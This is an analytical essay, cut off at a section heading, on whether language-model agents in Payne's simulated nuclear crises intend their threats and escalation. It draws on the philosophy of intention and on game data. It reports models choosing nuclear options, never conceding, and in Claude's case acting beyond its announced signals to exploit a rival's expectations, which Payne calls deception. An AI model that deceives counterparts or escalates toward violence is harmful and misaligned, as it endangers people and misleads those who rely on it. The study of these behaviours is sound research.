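# Whether language-model agents that threaten and escalate intend to

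## What escalation, threats and intentions are, and how a language-model agent makes a move

A language-model agent is a language model together with software that runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a written description of a situation and carries out the action given in the model's reply. Researchers have used such agents as national leaders in simulated crises. In some simulations, the agents threatened nuclear attack, announced one move while making another, and justified both in terms from deterrence theory. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), for example, three commercial models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

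Scholars dispute whether a language-model agent intends what it threatens or does. Some credit the model with aims, while others say it produces a character who has aims. Still others say that intention is the wrong concept here, or that it is unnecessary for assessing the danger. The dispute depends on what escalation, threat and intention mean, so anyone who uses these words loosely can assume an answer without noticing.

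### Escalation and the ladder

Herman Kahn, an American who wrote on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, defined escalation as any "increase in the level of conflict" in an international crisis (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025). Later definitions add different conditions. In *Back to the Brink*, an HCSS study of crisis management, a dispute escalates when at least one other party thinks a state's behaviour has crossed a threshold. Ifri, a French institute for international relations, describes escalation as belligerents' tendency to attack more forcefully or widely in order to gain advantage or avoid defeat. A navigational error can escalate a crisis under the first two definitions but not under Ifri's, because nobody makes such an error to gain anything.

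The first definition is safer for machines. If escalation requires a purpose, anyone who reports that a model escalated has already assumed it had one. So "escalation" here means a rise in the severity of a conflict that crosses a line another party recognises, whatever the cause.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study on managing escalation, distinguishes three ways that escalation happens. A combatant escalates deliberately when it intensifies the fighting to gain an advantage or send the enemy a signal. It escalates inadvertently when it does something on purpose that the enemy considers escalatory but it does not. It escalates accidentally when its operators bomb the wrong target or stray over a border, or when its leaders lose control of their forces. Only deliberate escalation involves an intention to escalate, and the side under attack may have trouble telling which kind it faces.

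Kahn arranged the possible moves in a crisis by severity on an escalation ladder with 44 rungs. The Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that he offered it as an aid to understanding and warned against treating it as a template for every crisis. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the ladder a "methodological device" and says that no path up it is inevitable.

Payne's simulation uses a ladder of 30 options, from Complete Surrender through sanctions and conventional war to Strategic Nuclear War. Each option has a score, from −95 to 1,000, but the models see only the verbal descriptions. A high score does not always mean that anyone fired a weapon, because some of the options are threats. Strategic Nuclear Threat, which means targeting major cities and demanding surrender, scores 850, while Limited Nuclear Use, a tactical strike on a military target, scores 450.

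### Threats

A threat is a conditional announcement meant to change someone else's conduct. The speaker says they will do something the hearer doesn't want if the hearer does, or fails to do, a particular thing. A declaration of war is not a threat in this sense because it doesn't depend on what the hearer does next. Strategists call the use of a threat to stop the hearer from acting deterrence. It works when it convinces the hearer that acting would do them more harm than good.

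Someone who makes a threat can intend to influence the hearer and can also intend to carry the threat out. A bluffer has only the first intention. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka points out that deterrence depends only on what the potential wrongdoer believes about the prospects of punishment. Bluffing will therefore usually be promising, unless the defender lies badly or the adversary is shrewd and knows the defender well. Kavka also notes that writers on strategy often claim instead that nuclear deterrence will fail unless the defending nation really intends to retaliate. Either way, a threat can influence its hearer even if the speaker doesn't intend to carry it out. Kahn went further and wrote that threats to use nuclear weapons "are a kind of use".

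The definition contains the word "meant", which assumes that the speaker can intend something, and whether a language model can is part of what is in question. If the model means nothing by its sentences, then strictly speaking it has never threatened anybody. Yet it would be odd not to call a message telling a rival to withdraw or face nuclear attack a threat, since the rival will read it and act on it. So when the speaker is a model, "threat" has to refer to the form of the announcement and the effect such announcements normally have, which leaves open whether the model had an intention of either kind.

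### From prompt to outcome

A turn in Payne's simulation starts when the harness puts together a prompt. The harness is everything around the model in an experiment: the prompts, the menu of moves, the goals, the rules and the code. The prompt specifies which leader the model plays (Premier Beta, for example, who is cunning, ambitious and fond of dramatic gestures), describes the crisis and its stakes, compares the two sides' forces, and lists what the opponent announced and did over the last five turns.

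The model handles this text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens before it (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). After the words "We should answer with a nuclear", a model might give 50 per cent to "signal", 30 per cent to "threat" and 2 per cent to "strike" (the figures are invented). Software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, but very often it samples, meaning it draws at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats until the text is complete.

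This procedure does not require a finished decision before the first word appears, but it allows for one, since the computation inside the model may already favour a particular ending. Predicting tokens does not rule out having intentions. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot have capacities such as reasoning because it merely predicts tokens. Inferring that it cannot intend would be the same mistake. The objective that shaped a model in training is not a complete account of what the model does, and developers train it further on other objectives before they release it.

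Payne's harness prompts the model for text in three phases. In the first, reflection, the model assesses the situation and the opponent's credibility. In the second, it forecasts the opponent's next move. In the third, it produces a signal, which is what the player announces, and an action, which is what it then chooses to do and may differ from the signal. The harness copies the text of each phase into the prompt for the next, so if the model happens to write a sentence about the opponent's bad faith in the first phase, that sentence changes the probabilities of everything after it, including each move on the menu.

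A player can threaten through its signal, which has a slot for a conditional statement of resolve, or through its action, since several of the available actions are threats. According to Payne's account of the design, neither player sees the other's signal until both have committed to their moves for the turn. By the time a rival reads a threat in a signal, the accompanying action has already taken effect, and the threat can deter only on later turns.

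The model produces only text, so a program has to find the chosen move in it. *Game Arena*, software that has models play board games, for example, samples the model, parses the move from its response, and plays that move. Models sometimes fail to name a legal move, and the designer has to decide what happens then. As a result, the program may play a move that the first response did not contain.

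In Payne's game, the program then compares the two sides' actions and shifts territory towards the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap. It also deducts losses from both sides' forces. An action at the nuclear levels has a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving up by one to three rungs, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The program tells the player whose action moved up that this was an accident, but shows the opponent only the more severe action.

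The accident rule can change a move a great deal. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose Expanded Nuclear Campaign, which consists of several tactical strikes and a threat of worse. The rule turned that into Strategic Nuclear War, an attack on the capital and on population centres. Payne makes clear in the main text that the model did not choose Strategic Nuclear War, but in a footnote describes the model as having chosen it. Readers who see only headlines can mistake the outcome for the model's choice more easily than Payne, who had the game records.

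An opponent or a reporter sees only the last stage, the outcome. A researcher with the logs can also see the prompt, the reasoning text and the choice that the program extracted. The logs usually omit the probabilities from which the software drew that choice, and the computation that produced them is even harder to examine. People who argue about what a model intended are often relying on evidence from different stages.

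### What it is to intend something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes three forms of intention, which philosophers of action take as their starting point. A president may intend to strike tomorrow, may be striking intentionally now, or may be striking with the further intention of regaining a province. A theory of intention has to explain what these forms have in common.

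Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) started from the second and third. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. A man who is asked why he is moving his arm up and down may reply that he didn't know he was moving it. In that case the question doesn't apply, and he was not moving his arm intentionally. Or he may answer that he is pumping water and, when asked why he is doing that, that he is filling the cistern. These answers form a series from means to end. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, notes that an agent who reasons about what to do goes through the same series backwards, from the end to the means.

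Thompson also recounts Anscombe's example of a shopper with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical. But if the list and the basket differ, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A prediction, like the detective's list, is supposed to match what happens, whereas someone with an intention acts to make it happen. Language models are first trained to predict the next word, so their output starts out like the detective's list. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether an agent's statement "I will strike at dawn" ever guides its actions as the shopper's list does.

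Unlike Anscombe, Donald Davidson held, in a 1963 paper, that reasons cause actions. His "primary reason" for an action combines a favourable attitude, such as a wish, towards actions of a certain kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. As Linne puts it in *Intention and Reasons for Action*, the primary reason for an action is its cause. Causation matters here because people can have one reason for an action and yet act on another. A leader may want the province back and believe that a strike will recover it, yet order the strike out of rage instead. Similarly, the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

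Davidson also held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action. The same order may be described as "hitting an airfield", "crossing the nuclear threshold" and "starting a general war", and the leader may have given it intentionally under the first description but not the last. The question of whether an agent acted intentionally is therefore incomplete unless we specify the description.

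Michael Bratman's theory fits agents that act over many turns better than either of these. Davidson came to accept that people can intend to do things they have not yet taken any step towards, and Bratman made such intentions the basic case. For Bratman, an intention is part of a plan and is distinct from a desire. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball and finish a paper today, but knows there is time for only one. The person can rationally have both desires, but intending to do both would be irrational, because a plan has to be one that the agent could carry out in full if the agent's beliefs are true.

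In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman gave intentions three roles. They raise further problems of means and ends, as when a general who has decided to take a province must work out how. They rule out options that conflict with them. They also guide the agent's efforts, so that the agent tracks whether the intended result is coming about and adjusts if it is not. Once adopted, a plan also persists. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the agent needs a special reason to give up a plan.

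On this theory, a person can try to bring something about without intending it. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, each with a target that is hard to hit. The machines are linked, and both shut down if the player is about to hit both targets. The player knows this but sensibly tries for both, since that improves the chance of hitting one, and hits the first target by skill. The player hit it intentionally. But if that means the player intended to hit it, then the player also intended to hit the second, having tried just as hard for it, and those two intentions could not both succeed. Holding both would be irrational, and the player was not irrational, so Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on intention gives another example. A man paid to pump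 water into a house discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted to harm them.

### The two bombers

The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman's best-known example, which concerns two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it to terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the bombing will also destroy the school next door and kill the children in it. He has worried about this a great deal and has concluded that the damage to the enemy's war effort outweighs it. Both pilots foresee the children's deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them, as a means to victory. For Strategic Bomber, they are a side effect.

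The two bombers differ in all three roles that an intention plays. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when the school is full, and Strategic Bomber doesn't. If each considers a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber must reject it because it would defeat his plan, but Strategic Bomber can go ahead. If the children leave before the raid, Terror Bomber has to go after them or find another target, while Strategic Bomber flies on to the plant.

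Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story doesn't tell us enough about the pilots' psychology. If both have the same beliefs about what would weaken the enemy, the story doesn't explain why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children at all. Di Nucci's target is the moral doctrine people have built on the example, that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Bratman used the example to study psychology and left that doctrine aside, so his contrast between the pilots still holds. But the objection does show that nobody can distinguish an agent's means from its side effects without knowing what the agent believes would cause what.

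In another of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had less territory than its rival on the last turn of a contest in which the side with more territory would take everything. It chose Limited Nuclear Use. In its rationale it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous and could invite retaliation, but that the alternative was certain strategic defeat. If a plan like the one it described lay behind the choice, regaining territory would have been the aim and the strike the means. It would have foreseen and accepted the risk of retaliation, as Strategic Bomber accepts the deaths. By its own account, GPT-5.2 had good reason to welcome restraint from its rival, which an agent aiming at a wider war would have treated as a setback.

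It is harder to tell whether the deaths are intended or a by-product. In the game, the side whose action ranks higher gains territory, and civilian casualties add nothing to the score. If a player attacked population centres only because that move ranks high, the deaths in the story would be a by-product. A leader inside the story who gave the same order to break the enemy's will would be Terror Bomber. The text of the order is the same in both cases, so which description fits a model depends on whether its plan, if it has one, is to win a game or to fight a war.

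### Four questions in one

"Did it intend this?" therefore runs together at least four questions:

1. Was there any aim at all?
2. Whose aim was it?
3. Was this outcome the aim, or a means to it, or a side effect?
4. Is the aim stable?

The first question has more possible answers than yes and no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes involuntary behaviour, the purposeful activity of a creature such as a spider, and intentional action in the full sense. A model might direct its moves towards winning as a spider directs its legs, without having anything that counts as a plan. Possible answers to the second question include the model, the character of Premier Beta, and the designer who wrote that the side with more territory takes everything. The third question is the one about the two bombers. The fourth question is whether the same aim would reappear ten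 turns later, or if the software drew different tokens, or if the prompt were worded differently. Bratman requires plans to persist, so on his account this is part of intending, but it also matters to someone who only wants to predict the agent.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A model could really aim to win and cause a nuclear war only as a side effect. An aim could belong entirely to the character and still appear in every run. A single unlucky draw could produce a clear, deliberate-sounding plan that would never appear again. The following sections discuss all four questions, starting with the case for the simplest answer to the first two, which is that there are aims and they are the model's own.

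## The case that escalating models have strategic aims

People usually infer others' aims from what they do. Someone who keeps pursuing the same result, and changes methods when the old ones fail, seems to want that result. By this standard, the models tested by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, seem to have had aims. Payne thinks they were practising strategy and deception. Several philosophers, writing about language models in general, have argued that such descriptions can be literally true.

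### How the models played

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, in which each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. They wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns. On every turn, both sides reflected, forecast and decided at the same time, so each had to guess the other's next move. Nine games had no deadline and could run to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won.

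In 95 per cent of games at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, and 76 per cent of games reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. A King's College London press summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first figure for nuclear signalling, which is milder than tactical use. That is also correct, because both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games. Payne's figure for tactical use is, if anything, a little high, because he counts every action that scores 450 or more, and two of the options in that range are threats.

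No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their moves. Payne suggests that training may have made the models able to learn escalation but not capitulation, which would not involve a strategy, or that they may have reasoned strategically that any concession would ruin their reputation.

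The three models played quite differently from one another, as Payne's figures show:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached strategic threats (850 or above) | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Actions above the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
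| Actions below the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average action score without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action score with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 provides the best evidence of an aim. Payne recorded the highest rung it reached in each game, and the median was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The accident rule raised two of the eight deadline peaks to 1,000, but the moves GPT-5.2 chose in those games scored 725 and 950. It never went above 450 without a deadline.

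GPT-5.2 played as someone would who wanted to avoid defeat but preferred not to use nuclear weapons. Restraint does little harm while there is always another turn, but on the last turn it means losing the game. On this reading, GPT-5.2 kept the same aim throughout and changed its means. A model that simply tended to write cautious or belligerent text would not obviously switch just when switching helps it avoid defeat.

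Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of its scenario, so the timing within a single game, where the scenario stays the same, is better evidence. In one game, due to end after turn 20, the rival was supposed to be plotting to overthrow the player's government. On turns 17, 18 and 19, GPT-5.2 chose actions scoring 175, 80 and 725. It wrote that turn 19 had to set the conditions for turn 20, that it was losing on territory, and that its rival was probably about to expand its own nuclear attacks. This is what means-end reasoning would look like, though it is only one game, and the rival's conduct was changing along with the time left.

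Bratman also holds that intentions rule out options, and Claude's play suggests an intention of this kind. Claude reached the level of strategic threats in 64 per cent of its games but never chose Strategic Nuclear War. In a game against Gemini, it wrote that threatening cities would show resolve "without actually using strategic weapons". An agent with a settled policy of threatening annihilation and going no further would produce this record, but so would a model with no such policy if its training had made it very unlikely to write an order to destroy cities.

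### Why Payne calls it deception

Claude's actions low on the ladder, below 200 points, matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the ladder, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had signalled, as did 60 per cent of those above 500 points. Payne concludes that Claude built trust while little was at stake and took advantage of it once the crisis turned nuclear.

Part of this contrast comes from how Payne counts matches. For his overall figures, an action matches a signal if it falls within 50 points of it. The conventional options all score between 3 and 100, so signalling border probes (50) and then launching a full-scale assault (80) counts as a match. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring rungs are 75 to 150 points apart, so only the exact move counts. If Payne used the same margin for the breakdown by level, Claude would almost inevitably look more reliable at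 the lower levels. He also appears to sort the turns by what Claude did rather than by what it signalled. A move near the top has many more rungs below it than above, so there are more ways for the signal to be lower than the action than higher.

The same margin applies to all three models, however, and their results differed. Claude's actions exceeded its signals more often than they fell short of them, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. So Claude did tend to do more than it had announced, even if the figures exaggerate how sharply it switched.

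To deceive a rival, a player has to try to make the rival believe something false. A mismatch between a player's signal and its action doesn't prove this, since players can change their minds or choose a signal carelessly. Payne relies on what the models wrote for evidence that they intended to deceive. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a plain-language account of the study, quotes Claude's reasoning from a turn in which it signalled conventional action but launched a major nuclear escalation. Claude wrote, "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses," and added that the escalation would exploit this miscalculation.

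That rationale describes a trick, but the false signal played little part in it. According to Payne's fullest account of the timing, the rival receives a signal too late to be misled about the accompanying action. If Claude deceived its rival, it did so through its earlier conduct, which its rationale refers to.

GPT-5.2's jump on turn 19 is harder to read as deception, because its signal on that turn was truthful: the action it signalled and the action it chose both scored 725. The attack completed a deception only if GPT-5.2 had held back over the previous 18 turns in order to strike later, rather than because it preferred restraint until time was running out. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but he leaves open whether it did so intentionally.

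Payne is firmer about the models' reasoning in general. In several games, the models wrote that a rival might see a signal as exploitable weakness, or that a rival's broken promises showed either deceit or poor impulse control. He writes that crediting them with such calculations "is not anthropomorphism, but direct observation", because they produced the assessments "unprompted as part of their decision process".

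"Unprompted" is too strong, because Payne's prompts asked for thoughts about other minds. On every turn, he required each player to judge whether the rival's signals matched its actions, how well the rival could predict the player's own moves, and how good the player was at forecasting and at judging its own reasoning. The player also had to explain how its action fitted its forecast. Payne observed only the text the players produced, and inferred that it recorded a calculation that guided the move.

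But a better version of his point is that the prompts asked the models to assess credibility without saying how it could be used, and the models came up with uses themselves. After one accident, for example, Claude noted that its rival could not know the escalation had been accidental, and that this might give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Nobody had suggested the idea, it suited the situation, and it led directly to a move. People would readily call it strategy if a human player had written it.

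### Whose style it was

Payne argues that the models were not just acting out the Cold War, because if the prompts had supplied the strategy, models given the same prompts should have played alike. The leader profiles and the balance of forces were the same for every model, and each model played both sides over the tournament, but the differences between the models persisted whichever side they played.

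In the scenario about alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly, and their game peaked at 850 and ended after 16 turns. A game between GPT-5.2 and Claude peaked at 575 and lasted 19 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. There was only one game of each kind, but the scenario was identical, so something in the models has to explain the difference.

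Payne finds similar styles in an earlier study he carried out with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025. They had models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma in an evolutionary tournament and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better over time if both cooperate. As Payne summarises the results, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile surroundings, where it proved catastrophic for them, and Anthropic's Claude was flexible. In their written rationales, the models discussed how long the game was likely to last and what the opponent was trying to do.

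These earlier models played a game with no nuclear weapons or heads of state, so if their styles did carry over, the nuclear scenario probably didn't produce them. But Payne judges the resemblance by eye, and part of it doesn't hold, because GPT-5.2 was as cooperative as its predecessors only in the games without a deadline. A consistent style is also not enough to show an aim. Two chess players can both want to win and play in different styles, and one player can keep the same style while trying to lose. Still, the comparison makes it more likely that something in the model partly drove the escalation. Someone who argues that the escalation reflects aims needs this to be true in order to say whose aims they are.

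### Aims as patterns in behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the right kind of behaviour is enough for having beliefs and desires. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work it out from physics. The second is to assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People take this stance when they play against a chess computer because they have no hope of calculating what its circuits will do. Dennett held that if the stance reliably predicts a wide variety of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires.

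Dennett argues in "Real Patterns" (1991) that such beliefs and desires are more than convenient fictions. Suppose someone wants to send a picture made up of black and white dots. They can list the colour of every dot, but if the picture consists of vertical bars with a few stray dots, they can save space by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. Dennett holds that if a shorter description of this sort exists, the pattern is really there, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Wanting something is a pattern of this kind in what an agent does. Saying that a leader wants the province back sums up hundreds of separate acts, with a few mistakes.

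Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, class Dennett and Davidson as interpretationists. On this view, an agent's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. GPT-5.2 might desire to avoid defeat and believe that no turns follow the final one. The model's internal workings don't bear directly on whether it has these beliefs and desires, so the fact that it works by predicting tokens is not an objection.

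How well Payne's games meet Dennett's standard is uncertain. A description in terms of aims has to predict something that simpler descriptions do not, and the simple rule "GPT-5.2 escalates when a deadline is near" covers the most striking result in the study without mentioning beliefs or desires. If GPT-5.2 wants to avoid defeat, it should not escalate near a deadline when it is comfortably ahead, and when it is behind it should escalate far enough to recover and no further. Payne described the games after seeing the results, and with only eight deadline appearances by GPT-5.2, he had few chances to test such predictions. An interpretationist can still say that the evidence so far favours an aim, and can say what evidence would change their mind.

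### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein make their own case without relying on interpretationism. They split the question in two, asking first whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and then whether the models have robust enough dispositions to act.

They answer yes to the first, after checking language models against five conditions taken from rival philosophical theories. A model's internal states should carry information about the world, help cause what the model does, and support reasoning of a familiar kind. Their structure should mirror that of what they represent, and they should have come about through some process of selection, which training arguably is.

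One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained only sequences such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a board, yet the model learned to produce legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that used only the network's internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model did equally well in games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which it could not have memorised because the researchers had left all such games out of its training.

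A model that can reconstruct a board from a list of moves can plausibly track who holds what territory and what the rival did last turn. This matters because an agent can hardly aim to change a situation it doesn't represent. But a model can represent who holds what territory without wanting to change it, so Goldstein and Levinstein need their second question.

They hesitate on that question. They dismiss the objection that a language model cannot act because it only produces text. They argue that a person who could only write messages would still have beliefs and desires, and that much human action now consists of text. They are impressed by coding agents, which break a task into parts, write the code, test it and try again when the plan fails. But they also raise several doubts.

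One doubt is that users supply the goals, as in Payne's games, where the scenario made clear that losing would be a disaster. This doubt seems weaker than the others. Soldiers get their objectives from orders, and an objective can become a soldier's own aim once they start working toward it. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that current agents are short-lived and start each session afresh, so they build up no lasting set of beliefs. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that the kind of training developers use to make models well-behaved gives them shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. What looks like one set of goals may be a mix from different sources.

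They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have goals. A small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as using many means to a single end. They think two replies are worth developing. One is that each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess in one session has no interest in the poems written in another. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different outputs, and that a model that gives inconsistent answers may sometimes be lying.

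These replies have opposite implications for Payne's results. If each session is a new agent, GPT-5.2 never changed from dovish to hawkish. Some games had a dovish agent and others a hawkish one, so Payne's account of a single character under changing pressure describes no actual agent. If there is one underlying goal, Payne's account may be right, but the goal may have nothing to do with territory or war. Both replies also make the view that models have aims harder to refute. If erratic play means many agents or a lying agent, and steady play means one honest agent, no pattern of play could count against aims. Goldstein and Levinstein see the need for a check, and propose studying how well a model's strategy in a game holds up when researchers vary the prompt.

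### From a threat to an intention

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue more directly for a bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which knows things, wants things, makes plans and acts on them. They start from the claim, which they consider obvious, that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when asked for the capital of France. They then add connections that most people accept without argument for humans. Answering a question is a speech act, an action performed by saying something. Anyone who acts has an intention that gives the action its goal and shape, and anyone who has an intention has the goal of realising it.

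The argument works just as well for a threat as for an answer. On the last turn of one of Payne's deadline games, Gemini announced that it would launch a full strategic nuclear attack on its rival's population centres unless the rival ceased all operations. If Gemini threatened its rival, it performed a speech act, so it acted, and so it had an intention and a goal. Cappelen and Dever treat each step as a reasonable inference that only strong evidence to the contrary could block, though they don't insist that the steps follow from the nature of action and intention.

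Much of their book answers objections to the first step. Some sceptics say that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, and nobody concludes that it is just pigment. Others point to models' silly mistakes, but children say bizarre things, adults misremember and contradict themselves, and no one infers that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever also deny that people who say "ChatGPT answered me" are speaking loosely or playing along with a pretence. In their view, simple observations like this are better evidence than any theory of the mind, since humans learned that other humans have minds long before they knew any neuroscience.

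A sceptic who is sure that Gemini has no intentions can accept that a threat requires them, and conclude that Gemini only produced the words of a threat. Whether to accept that conclusion depends on whether we are more certain that Gemini made a threat or that it has no intentions. When ChatGPT names Paris, the user learns the capital of France, whatever is going on inside the model. It is less clear that Gemini has threatened anyone in a crisis game, because the game involves no real nuclear arsenal or population centre. People watching a play also hear threats without concluding that the actors are threatening each other.

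Even if the argument succeeds, Gemini's threat shows only that it intended to threaten its rival. It does not show that Gemini intended to carry out the attack, since a bluffer would make the same threat, or that it wanted the territory it was supposedly fighting for.

### What an intention would have to do inside a model

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for intentions in the models' internal workings. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Iwan Williams*), he describes five marks of an intention, drawing heavily on Bratman.

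The first mark of an intention is that it directs action. In Anscombe's example, a shopper's list directs what he buys, while the list made by a detective following him only records it. Intentions can also concern the distant future or the next few seconds, and they can be abstract, like the intention to get a well-paid job, which leaves nearly all the details open. The last two marks, commitment to a course of action and a role in further planning, are familiar from Bratman.

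Williams thinks that these marks come in degrees and that a state can have some without the others. So he doubts that "Do language models have intentions?" has a clean yes or no answer, and prefers to ask in which respects a given internal state resembles an intention. He asks this about structures that other researchers have found inside language models. One of these, the function vector, encodes a task that the model has picked up from examples. Given the pairs rich and poor, young and old, big and small, and then the word "up", a model will continue with "down". Here the function vector encodes the task of giving opposites and seems to direct what the model does next. Williams concludes that the internal states of current models resemble intentions in some respects but not in others. His interviewer suggested that the resemblance is weakest on commitment.

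Commitment is also the mark that would be hardest to see in Payne's games. His design carries the record of both sides' signals, actions and outcomes from one turn to the next, and a model that formed a plan on turn 3 would have to work it out again from that record on turn 4. The same model, reading a similar record, might well reach the same plan, and its play would look as steady as that of someone who had made a decision and stuck to it. For Bratman, though, an agent with a settled intention does not have to choose again each time, and will keep to the plan even when a fresh look would slightly favour something else. One could test for this by waiting until a model has settled on a course, changing the situation to slightly favour another, and seeing whether the model keeps to its plan.

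Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models are easier to assess for philosophers who identify beliefs and desires with internal states than for those who don't, because every number in the network can be inspected. But inspection requires access to the network, and the companies that own Payne's three models do not publish theirs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to answer the question, and that researchers need to ground them in behaviour. If they are right, researchers would still need evidence from how the models play, even with full access to the networks.

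### Which aim?

Even if GPT-5.2 had an aim in Payne's games, it is hard to say what the aim was. On the reading given earlier, it wanted to avoid defeat and kept nuclear weapons for the last resort. Payne suspects instead that it wanted above all to avoid escalation. He notes that in the open-ended games it stayed restrained even while it was losing and even though restraint never improved its position, which would be odd for an agent determined not to lose. In one of those games it described its objective as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne attributes this preference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. On his reading, the deadline then overrode the preference without removing it, since GPT-5.2 still confined its strikes to military targets. Its behavior would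 also fit Goldstein and Levinstein's example of a stable goal, pleasing the user, because a model with that goal would play the kind of leader that each scenario's author seemed to want.

GPT-5.2's moves are consistent with all three aims, but the aims would lead to different behaviour in cases that Payne's tournament did not isolate. An agent that wants to avoid defeat would take a concession on the last turn if that would save its position. One that wants to avoid escalation might take it even at some loss, and one that wants to please might do whatever the prompt hinted at. These differences matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to let such a model advise a government. Dennett would add that there may be no fact about which description is correct. In "Real Patterns" he allowed that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions,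 and predict it equally well.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals" to systems that act. They combine behaviour with evidence from inside the model, starting with a very simple task in which an agent has to cross a grid to reach a particular square. Because they set the goal and can compute the best route, they can measure how far the agent strays from that route as the grid grows. In Payne's game, nobody knows what a perfect player would do on turn 19 against a rival who may be bluffing, so nobody can measure how far GPT-5.2 fell short of any aim it might have had.

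## The case that the aims belong to a role the model plays

On the role-play view, a model's apparent aims belong to the character whose words it produces, and the model has none of its own. An actor playing a tyrant can threaten to burn a city without wanting to burn one. In Payne's games, the models wrote in the first person as national leaders, so when Gemini mentioned "my reputation for unpredictability", the reputation belonged to the leader it was playing.

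### How a text predictor comes to produce characters

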